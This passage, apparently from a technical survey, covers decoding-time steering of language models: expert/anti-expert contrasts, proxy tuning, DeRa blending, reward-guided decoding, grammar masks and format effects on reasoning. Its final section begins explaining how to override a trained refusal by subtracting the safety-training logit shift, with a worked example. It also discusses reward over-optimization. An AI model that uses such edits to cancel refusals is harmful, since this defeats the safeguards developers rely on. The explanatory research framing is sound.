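Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used the contrast between two models directly as the correction. They trained an expert on text with a desired quality and an anti-expert on text without it, and then computed

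z = z_base + α(z_expert − z_anti-expert)

Here z stands for the logits and α for the strength. The edit multiplies each token's original probability by (P_expert / P_anti-expert)^α. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in parentheses is the factor by which the token changes the odds that the text belongs to the desired class. The software first removes every token outside the base model's top-k or top-p set. Otherwise, a token that makes no sense in context could be chosen because the expert and anti-expert happened to disagree about it.

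The main experiment used two guiding models trained on about 1.4 million non-toxic and 160,000 toxic online comments, with α set to 2. GPT-2 Large then wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows how often an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 as toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

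| Method | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| More training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The expert did little by itself, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. Smaller guiding models worked equally well, with a toxic share of 11.8%. Three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments brought toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level. The method also cut the toxic share from 51.5% to 11.1% on a GPT-3 model for which only the 100 most probable tokens were available at each step.

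### Transferring a small model's training to a large one

An expert and anti-expert can also be the same small model after and before training. Their difference then represents what the training changed, and the software can add it to a large model that never had that training:

z = z_large + (z_small, tuned − z_small, untuned)

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this emulated fine-tuning, and *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls it proxy tuning. All three models must use the same vocabulary, because the software adds and subtracts their logits token by token.

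Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The logits below are invented, and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| | " Paris" | " Beijing" | " 1955" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Small tuned model | 2 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Small untuned model | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Tuned minus untuned | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Edited logit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
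| Edited probability | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The large model gives " 1955" a probability of 0.71. The year is right, but the question asks for a place. The small tuned model favours a place but puts 0.61 on Beijing, the wrong city. Training lowered the small model's score for the year and raised its scores for both cities equally. Adding these changes to the large model's scores therefore shifts it from a year towards a place, but keeps its correct preference for Paris over Beijing. Doubling the changes would nearly eliminate " 1955", but Paris would still be 7.4 times as likely as Beijing.

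In their proxy-tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues used the untuned and chat versions of Meta's 7-billion-weight (7B) Llama 2 to guide the untuned 70B version.

| Test | Untuned 70B | Tuned 7B alone | Proxy-tuned 70B | Directly tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
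| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Truthfulness, open answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

On average, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models. It almost matched direct tuning at following instructions and surpassed it on open-ended answers, but closed only 53% of the gap in mathematics.

The results for code were weaker still. With a 7B code model as the expert, the guided 13B model solved 65.7% of one set of programming problems, less than the 68.9% the expert solved alone. The guided 70B model solved 70.7%, while a 70B model trained on code solved 89.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger general model adds little once the small one has specialized. The correction can contain only what the small model learned, and a large model learns more from the same training.

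A recomputed difference can change a token's score greatly at one step and barely at all at others, which a fixed bias can't do. The expert for one mathematics test had learned to write four hash symbols before its final answer, a format that was absent from the large model's training data. More than 99.7% of the guided answers included the symbols. The small models' scores for the hash symbols differ greatly only where the symbols belong.

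Mitchell and colleagues also tried the reverse combination, adding a large model's tuning to a small untuned model. Using a larger model's tuning mainly made answers more helpful, while using a larger untuned model mainly made them more accurate. A large untuned model with a small model's tuning achieved nearly 70% of the factual improvement from tuning the large model itself. Each token takes one run of the large model and two of the small one. The small tuned model can also draft several tokens ahead for the full combination to check, which made generation up to 2.5 times as fast without changing the distribution of the texts.

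### Using a prompt in place of a second model

A single model can supply both sides of the contrast if it runs once with an added instruction and once without. *PREADD* (2023) defines the correction as

c = ln P(token | instruction, prefix) − ln P(token | prefix)

Adding c once gives the same result as an ordinary prompt. Multiplying c by 2 strengthens the instruction's effect, and a negative multiplier steers the text away from what the instruction encourages. *CoS* (Pandey, He and colleagues, 2024) scales the influence of personal details in this way, for example to adapt a physics explanation to a user who writes "I am a toddler".

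Recent versions combine this contrast with other signals or apply it to newer models. *SyRuP* (2026) compares the logits under a developer's system prompt with those under a neutral prompt, and adds a learned score for how well each token follows the system prompt. It changes only tokens that were already plausible under the original model. *STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026) contrasts careful and offensive generation within Llama 3.1 8B to suit users with different sensitivities to toxic language. It reduced the gap between the measured toxicity and the user's preferred level by an average of 12.65%, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by less than 1%. An automatic classifier supplied the toxicity scores, so it is unclear whether users would notice the difference.

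The original classifier and expert methods have not performed best in newer tests. In their 2026 experiments with SWAI, An and colleagues also ran GeDi and DExperts on the untuned Llama 3.1 8B model. Across the three reading levels, GeDi reached the target 39.0% of the time and DExperts 35.1%, about the same as the prompt and less than half as often as SWAI. On politeness, DExperts scored 68.8%, between the prompt and SWAI, while GeDi scored 22.1%. In the toxicity test, DExperts was almost as accurate as SWAI, at 76.9%.

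Contrasting two opposite classes suits toxicity better than it suits three reading levels, which may explain part of this pattern. An and colleagues also had reason to favour their own method, and the older methods depend heavily on how well their guiding models are trained. Even so, the results show that a correction that varies with the prefix can do worse than a simple word table if its estimates are poor.

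### Imitating stronger or weaker training

The models in a difference method can all be the same size. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, blend a reference model with a version of it that has had preference training. Their method, DeRa, computes

z = λ z_trained + (1 − λ) z_reference

The software uses the reference model alone when λ = 0 and the trained model alone when λ = 1. Values between 0 and 1 approximate the effect of weaker training, and values above 1 that of stronger training. Adjusting λ can therefore weaken or reinforce a trained refusal.

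The formula comes from the same objective as the ideal correction, with the penalty written as β instead of τ, so training ideally multiplies each text's probability by exp(r/β). Dividing β by λ raises this factor to the power λ. Comparing the trained and reference models reveals the factor for any text, up to a constant, so nobody has to train again:

P_new(text) ∝ P_reference(text) × [P_trained(text) / P_reference(text)]^λ

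This equation is exact for whole texts if training found the best solution. Using it exactly would require computing the product for every possible text before rescaling. DeRa instead applies the formula to one token at a time and rescales at every step, which gives a different result.

Suppose the reference model starts an answer with A or B equally often. Half the endings after A are excellent and half are poor, while every ending after B is fair. Training multiplies the probabilities of excellent, poor and fair texts by 9, 1 and 5 before rescaling. The average factor after A is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the same as after B, so the trained model also starts with each half the time. Training at twice the strength would square the factors to 81, 1 and 25. The average would then be 41 after A and 25 after B, so the retrained model would start with A 62% of the time. DeRa with λ = 2 leaves the split at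 50%, because the two existing models give the same probabilities for the first token.

Retraining depends on the average of the squared factors, while blending uses the square of their average. The two agree if all the endings after a token earn the same reward, and they differ more as those rewards vary more. Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning also rescale at every step, so they have the same limitation.

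The approximation can be good enough to guide training decisions. Liu and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, then compared DeRa at values of λ from 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at the corresponding strengths. Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The blended and retrained models had similar win rates, even with λ well above 1, and both sets of results showed that the original penalty had been too strict. DeRa doubles the time and memory needed for decoding because it runs two models of the same size, so Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a promising strength and then training a single model at that strength.

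### Predicting the final reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to score answers as people would, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward-guided decoding as the decoding-time equivalent of this training. It is difficult because the reward comes only once the answer is finished, while the software has to choose each token before then.

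Controlled decoding replaces the missing information with a forecast. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a second network to predict V, the average final reward if the original model finished the text after a given token. The correction is V times a strength λ:

P_new(token | prefix) ∝ P(token | prefix) × exp(λV(prefix, token))

V is close to the logarithm of the soft value when rewards vary little. In the earlier example of " plus" and " minus", the two values of V are 0.6 and 0.2, so they differ by 0.40, while the ideal correction is 0.41. The two measures can differ much more when rewards vary widely. If one token leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chances and another always leads to 5, V is 5 for both. With τ = 1, the logarithm of the soft value is 9.3 for the first token and 5 for the second. The ideal correction favours the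 first token because later edits can steer the text towards the reward of 10.

The experiments used a small version of PaLM 2. For helpful and harmless answers, token-by-token guidance improved little on the alternatives, which included several kinds of fine-tuning. Mudgal and colleagues got better results by sampling several short blocks of text, keeping the block with the highest predicted reward and continuing from there. This method selects text without changing any logits. It still did not match best-of-n sampling on helpfulness and harmlessness.

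The prediction networks' poor forecasts may be part of the reason. Given two finished answers, they identified the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

### Why reward models misjudge unfinished answers

A simpler approach is to give the unfinished answer to an ordinary reward model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the ten most probable tokens, attach each one to the text so far, and use the reward model's score as the correction:

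score(token) = original score + w × r(prefix + token)

Guiding decoding with a reward model requires no training beyond that of the reward model, which has to score ten candidates at each step. With a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B model, the average reward was about 20% higher than with greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the guided answer as better or equally good 64% of the time. The GPT-4 comparison is stronger evidence because the same reward model both guided the text and measured the 20% gain.

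*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a basic flaw in this approach. A reward model usually learns from pairs of finished answers, and its training checks only whether the better answer in each pair scores higher. The paper proves that, because training ignores the scores of unfinished answers, a model can fit its training data perfectly and still give unfinished answers any scores at all.

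In an extreme case, every text scores zero until its last token, so the guidance does nothing until the answer is nearly complete. A real reward model is more likely to score an unfinished text as if it were the whole answer, which makes the score a poor predictor of the finished answer's quality. For example, "You can treat a small burn by" is a good start, but it would be a useless reply if it ended there.

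Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on unfinished answers as well. If people preferred one answer to another, PARGS treats its first ten tokens as better than the other's first ten, and does the same at every other length. This can be wrong for a single pair, since a bad answer may begin well. But with enough data, the difference between two openings' scores reflects the chance that one will lead to the preferred answer. PARGS still does not reproduce ordinary preference training exactly, because that would require summing over all possible endings.

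They compared methods on three tasks and scored the results with a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning method developers commonly use with a reward model.

| Method | Summaries (GPT-2 Large) | Dialogue (Llama 2 7B) | General instructions (Zephyr 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
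| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |
| Best of 10 answers | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS has a clear advantage over ARGS for summaries, but in dialogue the advantage is only 0.09, less than the standard error of 0.19. Best-of-10 sampling had by far the highest reward on two of the three tasks, though the gap was smaller when GPT-4 judged the outputs. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PARGS to the best of ten 36% of the time and rated another 11% of comparisons as ties.

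Generating ten answers adds nine times the computation of generating one. The computation PARGS adds depends on the size of the reward model relative to the language model. It was 4.3 times the base computation with GPT-2 Large and 0.47 times with Llama 2 7B, which was about twenty times as large as its reward model.

### Reward models that score every token

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoided separate scores for each candidate by using a language model as the reward model. They define an answer's reward as the sum of the log-probabilities that this second model gives to its tokens. Training adjusts those log-probabilities until preferred answers have higher sums than rejected ones. Each term then serves as the reward for one token, and decoding follows

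P_new(token | prefix) ∝ P_base(token | prefix) × P_reward(token | prefix)^(1/β)

The correction is (1/β) ln P_reward, which the reward model computes for the whole vocabulary in a single run. In advice about dealing with disagreement, a reward model trained on harmlessness data gave high rewards to words such as "respect" and "kind" and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel".

Xu and colleagues proved that this form loses no generality. Subtracting a constant for each prompt turns any reward for whole answers into log-probabilities without changing which answers the training favours. The proof concerns whole answers, but during generation the software rescales the probabilities at every step, so the result is only approximate, as with DeRa.

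The method was tested on LLaMA 7B with 300 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of a DPO-trained model. The times are for generating 128 tokens on one graphics processor. Transfer-Q generates short continuations for ten candidate tokens before choosing one, and CARDS chooses among short segments of text.

| Method | Wins against DPO | Losses against DPO | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 s |
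| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 63.6% | 130.5 s |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 54.0% | 87.1 s |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 45.1% | 7.3 s |

GenARM matched fine-tuning here, and ARGS fell far behind even though it took about as long. In a second experiment, a 7B reward model guided a 70B model from the Tulu 2 family. This guidance recovered more than 70% of the improvement from training the 70B model with DPO, so, like proxy tuning, it fell short of training the large model directly. It outperformed choosing the best of 16 complete answers.

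Developers can also combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and an operator can change their weights from one request to the next. GenARM needs a separate reward model for each goal, while its successors *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) use one reward model that adapts to the chosen balance. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) departs further from the original approach by using the reward model's gradients to choose a few tokens to insert at selected points. The language model writes the rest.

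### When guidance is too strong

Every reward model makes errors, and guidance multiplies them by its weight. If a reward model overrates a token by 2 points, the error makes that token e², or 7.4, times as likely relative to the others at a weight of 1, and e⁶, or about 400, times as likely at a weight of 3. The tokens that gain most are often those with the largest errors in their favour. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up while the quality it was supposed to represent goes down.

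The effect also accumulates over a text. If token-by-token guidance raises the probability of each token in a bad answer by 10%, a 100-token answer becomes about 13,800 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, can make any particular answer at most n times as likely, because the original model still has to write it in one of n attempts. This may help explain why best-of-n performs so well in the comparisons above.

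When Khanov and colleagues increased the weight in ARGS, the answers became less relevant to the prompt, and beyond a certain point even the reward fell. They suggest that a high weight favours tokens with an immediate gain over those that lead to a better answer. Mudgal and colleagues found that guiding a model towards helpful and harmless answers also made the answers longer. When they added a penalty to keep the length unchanged, the win rate dropped, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from length.

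Difference methods have no explicit reward, but they can fail in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the gap between a trained model's log-probabilities and those of its reference acts as a reward. A large multiplier exaggerates whatever the training got wrong. In one DeRa experiment, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as natural prose without adding anything. At λ = 2, it invented fewer claims than at low values of λ. At λ = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. In another experiment, a chat model at λ = 10 still refused to explain how to make a fake credit card, but its words began to run together.

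Most of these methods edit only the scores of tokens to which the original model already gives a high probability, which prevents the worst failures. The correction's weight still has to suit the task. Researchers usually choose it by testing several values, which works only if their measure of quality is independent of the reward that guides the text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* replaces this search with a calculation. The developer sets a limit on safety costs, and the method uses that limit to calculate the balance between reward and cost.

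## Forbidding outputs outright: masks, grammars and the distortion they cause

A bias or a reward-based correction makes some tokens less likely but leaves them possible. Software that reads a model's output often needs more certainty. A flight-booking program, for example, may fail if a date arrives in the wrong format. A mask removes this risk by ruling out every token that would break the format.

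### How a schema becomes a mask

JSON is a text format that stores data as named fields inside braces, as in {"size": "small"}. A JSON schema lists the fields a document must contain and the values each one may take. Software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how, before each token is generated, a program called an incremental parser reads the text so far and determines which tokens could continue it towards a valid text. The software masks all the others.

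Suppose a schema requires one field, "size", with the value "small" or "large". At the start, the parser allows only tokens that begin with an opening brace, and then only pieces of the field's name. When the model reaches the value, it can choose either word, but once it has written "s", it can only complete "small". The parser allows the end-of-text token only after the closing brace.

The parser must also track half-written words, because tokens do not line up with the units of the grammar. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a grammar for logical formulas with the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". After "bv", all three remain possible until the next letter. Checking a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens from scratch at every step would be slow, so many tools do part of the work in advance. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient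 Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, made this preparation about 18 times as fast.

Without a mask, a program can check the finished text against the schema and ask the model to try again if the text doesn't match. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* says that retries take time and money and may never succeed, while a mask makes invalid output impossible. According to Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM*, masking in version 0.31 of the vLLM server brings newer Kimi and DeepSeek models to 100% schema accuracy in tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software.

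The guarantee holds only if the model finishes before it reaches its token limit, and it covers only the output's format. A tool call can have all the right fields and still book the wrong flight. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports an extreme case in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. When a mask forced the model's answers to competition mathematics problems into XML, another structured format, accuracy fell by 59 points, compared with 3 points when the prompt asked for XML without a mask. Under the mask, the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

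### Masking is not conditioning

Masking invalid tokens does not produce the same mix of texts as sampling without a mask and discarding the invalid texts. Suppose an unmasked model starts with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time, and goes on to produce a valid text 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Out of 1,000 texts, 900 begin with A, of which 9 are valid, and 100 begin with B, of which 90 are valid. Only about 9% of the 99 valid texts therefore begin with A, whereas a mask that allows both tokens would still start 90% of texts with A.

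Conditioning on validity means keeping only the valid texts, in their original proportions. Masking gives a very different result. Both A and B can lead to a valid text, so the mask leaves both untouched, and the software picks A 90% of the time. After A, it then has to force the text into one of the rare valid endings.

The correct next-token probabilities are

P(token | prefix, valid) ∝ P(token | prefix) × c(prefix, token)

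where c is the chance that the unmasked model would finish with a valid text after that token. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call c the expected future grammaticality. It is the soft value for a reward that only valid texts earn, so the ideal edit adds ln c to each logit: −4.6 for A and −0.1 for B. A mask treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero. The two agree when c is the same for every allowed token, and they differ most when a likely token rarely leads anywhere valid.

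Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Mixtral, an open-weight model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without a mask, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 or any five binary digits starting with 1, and the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the grammar allows only 00000.

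Ordinary sentences can run into the same problem. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no good way to continue. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the same distortion occurs when a grammar mask is used with speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a quick model draft tokens for a larger one to check.

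The distortion can also hide errors. Suppose that in the example above, valid texts starting with B are correct and those starting with A are wrong.

| Method | Correct | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 9% | 0.9% | 90.1% |
| Mask | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Discard invalid texts and retry | 91% | 9% | 0% |

The mask slightly increases the share of correct texts, but it turns failures that a program could have detected into wrong answers that look fine.

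### Repairs and what they cost

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes rejection sampling, which discards invalid texts and tries again, as a common way to get valid ones. This method keeps the relative probabilities the model gave the valid texts, but it needs about ten attempts per valid text in the example above and could need millions with a strict grammar.

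Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates c from the texts it has already generated. It starts with c = 1 for every allowed token, exactly like a mask. After each text, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates of c along that text's path. Suppose the mask removes all the invalid endings at the second token. After one text that starts with A, the estimate for A falls to 0.01, and the chance of picking A next time drops from 90% to 8%. If a later text starts with B, the estimate for B falls to 0.9, and the chance of picking A rises to the correct 9%.

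Real grammars have far more paths to explore. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 texts per problem from the model Mistral 7B. On one programming problem, ASAp gave a correct solution 1,588 times and the mask 12 times. On another, the mask gave 363 correct solutions and ASAp 69, because the mask's bias happened to favour the most likely output. For some problems, ASAp's distribution had barely improved after 2,000 texts. When Özgü and colleagues tried ASAp on a full grammar for SQL, a language for querying databases, it took about 84 minutes to produce one text.

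Sequential Monte Carlo avoids this long learning period by writing several texts in parallel. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for controlling language models. At each step, the software multiplies each text's weight by the total probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allowed, so texts that the mask forces onto unlikely tokens lose weight. When the weights become very unequal, the software drops low-weight texts and copies high-weight ones.

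With ten texts in the example, about nine start with A and one with B. After the mask removes the invalid endings, each A text has a weight of 0.01 and the B text has a weight of 0.9. A's share of the total weight is therefore 0.09/0.99, or 9%, which is correct. However, all ten texts start with A 35% of the time, and then the method has no B text to promote.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues added checks that are too slow for a mask, such as simulating a plan or confirming that a column belongs to the right database table, in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025). They tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B, generating ten texts at a time.

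| Method | Database queries | Planning goals |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53.1% | 6.3% |
| Mask | 55.9% | 8.6% |
| Mask with corrected weights | 59.7% | 8.3% |
| Full method with slow checks | 62.0% | 41.9% |

Correcting the distortion gave a modest gain on database queries and none on planning goals, where nearly all the improvement came from the extra information in the checks and from copying promising texts. The checks rarely took more than 30 milliseconds per token, but the model also generated ten texts instead of one.

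Even an ordinary mask is slow if checking a token means running a program, because the software has to run it on every token in the vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling draws a token from the unmasked model and checks only that one. If that token is invalid, the software removes it and draws again. This gives exactly the same distribution as a full mask and usually takes two or three checks. On one set of text patterns, it cut the time per text from 6.91 seconds to 0.13.

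Sequential Monte Carlo also needs the total probability of the allowed tokens, which the software no longer calculates. It therefore keeps drawing until it finds a second valid token and estimates the total as

(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ (psi) is the combined probability of the tokens it rejected before the first valid one, and n is the number it rejected in both rounds. Each estimate is rough, but the average is exactly right. Suppose one valid token has probability 0.2 and one invalid token has 0.8. The estimate is 1 in 4% of cases, 0.5 in 16% and 0.1 in 80%, which averages 0.2.

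Lipkin and colleagues compared single constrained texts with groups of five weighted ones.

| Task | No constraint | Constraint at each step | Five weighted texts | Time, one constrained text → five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 3.8 s → 10.5 s |
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.8% | 1.1 s → 5.3 s |
| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 52.8% | 0.8 s → 2.6 s |
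| Text patterns | 57.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.1 s → 0.4 s |

Correction helped most where the checker could not detect every violation early. The JSON checker could not detect some schema errors until the document was complete, so only 78.1% of even the constrained texts were valid. For text patterns, the checker allowed a prefix only if a valid ending existed, and correction did not help.

Another option is to learn c in advance. For SHIM, Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 texts from a model without a mask, labelled each as valid or invalid, and trained a small classifier to predict the label from the parser's state and the next token. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the predicted probability of validity to the logits of the allowed tokens. This applies the approach of FUDGE, the classifier method described earlier, to a single grammar. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, the average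 KL divergence from the correctly conditioned distribution was 0.16 with a mask and 0.04 with SHIM's logistic-regression version. SHIM was also slightly faster, at 2.5 seconds per text against 3.0, probably because it avoids openings that lead to long forced endings. On database queries, it beat the mask in three of four cases, but four cases are too few to show how well it generalizes.

*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model to suit the grammar. Scores on three tasks rose by an average of 9.8 points over greedy decoding with a mask, with no extra computation during generation. The training requires access to the weights, which the sampling methods leave unchanged.

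### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a structured format. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in plain text and 48.9% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76.0% to 49.3%. Those prompts requested the format but did not enforce it. The researchers also tested JSON mode, a setting on hosted models that they assumed worked by masking. It usually gave the lowest reasoning scores.

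One cause was the order of the fields. When asked for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing any reasoning. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list, JSON mode often matched or beat plain text. Tam and colleagues also found that a strict schema lowered GPT-4o mini's GSM8K score from 94.6% to 91.7% but raised its score on the last-letters task from 83.1% to 86.1%.

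Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published by .txt, the company that makes the open-source masking library Outlines. Kurt objected that the plain-text and JSON tests had used different prompts, and that one JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or any fields. Kurt also showed that scores depended on the method used to extract answers. On the same recorded plain-text responses, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used, and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

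Kurt then repeated the three reasoning tests on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Scores were slightly higher with masking than without it: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The last-letters test has 150 questions, so its difference is six answers. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but so far as this model is concerned, an independent review found the reply "very compelling". That review, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), still concluded that structured output can do harm.

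Later studies separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Structured answers were usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, and a model was more likely to get a question wrong when its answer was much shorter than usual. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

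*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. Asking for JSON barely lowered GSM8K accuracy, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, 4.4 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The models' separate reasoning step was off, so they had to show any working inside the JSON.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that helps explain the disagreement. The proof assumes that the model has already finished its reasoning and that the mask allows the correct answer. At each step, masking divides each allowed token's probability by the total probability of all allowed tokens. That total is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall. In experiments with the same prompt and format, masked answers scored as well as or better than unmasked ones. Some of the gain arose because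 correct answers in the wrong format were counted as wrong.

The proof does not apply when the mask also covers the reasoning. The mask can then push the model into a worse line of reasoning or leave it no room to reason at all. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text but only 10% when it had to reply with a function call, because it filled in the fields without working through the problem first. Whether the model can reason before the mask takes effect therefore explains much of the conflicting evidence. The remaining loss varies so much between models that developers have to measure it for the one they use.

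### When the schema leaves no way to decline

Everything so far assumes that the schema allows a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues note that masking can do harm when the schema does not. Suppose an online shop uses a model to sort customers' messages, and the schema has a single field that must contain "refund" or "exchange". A customer asks what time the shop opens on Sunday. Suppose also that, without the mask, the model would write "neither" 90% of the time, "refund" 6% and "exchange" 4%. The mask removes "neither" and rescales the rest, so "refund" rises to 60% and "exchange" to 40%. Under greedy decoding, the model writes "refund" every time. The shop's software receives a valid record and may start a refund that nobody requested.

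Other fields can force a guess in the same way. If a schema requires a customer's age as a number, the model has to supply one even when the message doesn't mention it. A free-text field is less restrictive because the model can write "not stated" or ask a question. A schema with only fixed choices and numbers blocks refusals, questions and expressions of doubt, however strongly the model's training favours them. Forcing a tool call has a similar effect, and some APIs no longer allow it.

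A low total probability for the allowed tokens can serve as a warning. In the shop example the total is only 0.10, and the server could send such messages to a member of staff. However, a low total may only mean that the model would have started with a phrase such as "This message is about". Reported log-probabilities can also mislead if the server calculates them from the edited logits rather than the raw ones. "Refund" would then show 60% instead of 6%, making a forced guess look like moderate confidence.

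The remedy is to include a way out in every schema, such as a value for "unknown" or "declined", but its wording matters. Suppose the model gives "neither" a probability of 0.899 and "unknown" 0.001. If the shop adds only "unknown" to the list, the model will choose it 1% of the time, because the mask only rescales the original probabilities, even though the two words mean the same thing here. If the shop adds "neither" instead, the model will choose it 90% of the time. The prompt should therefore explain the option, so that the model gives it a suitable probability before the mask applies.

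If the schema offers "declined" but still requires an answer field, the model must make up an answer even when it declines. A better schema has two alternative forms, one with an answer and one with a short explanation or a question for the user. The field that selects the form should come after any reasoning field, so that the model generates its reasoning before choosing whether to answer.

An option to decline can also lead a model to decline questions it could have answered. The reasoning tests above include only questions that have answers, so they do not show how often a model would use such an option correctly. To find out, the shop would need to test the schema on ordinary refund and exchange requests and on messages that fit neither category, then count how often the model guesses a category when neither fits and how often it declines when one does.

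## Overriding a trained refusal: why it can work and when it fails

A schema that leaves no way to decline can override a refusal by accident. People can also override one deliberately, sometimes with edits much smaller than a mask. Whether a small edit is enough depends on how large a change safety training made to the scores and where in the answer it made it.

### What bypassing a preference means

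The shift that training gives one token at a given prefix is

shift(prefix, token) = ln p_trained(token | prefix) − ln p_base(token | prefix)

Bypassing a trained preference means cancelling this shift during decoding:

edited score = ln p_trained − w × shift

With w = 1, the software samples from exactly the base model's probabilities at that step. With w between 0 and 1, part of the preference remains. This is DeRa's blend, with λ = 1 − w. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so the preference returns as soon as the edit stops.

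Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can open its reply to a harmful request in only three ways.

| Opening | Base model | Trained model | Shift | Half the shift cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.97 | +2.27 | 0.668 |
| Willing answer | 0.60 | 0.01 | −4.09 | 0.166 |
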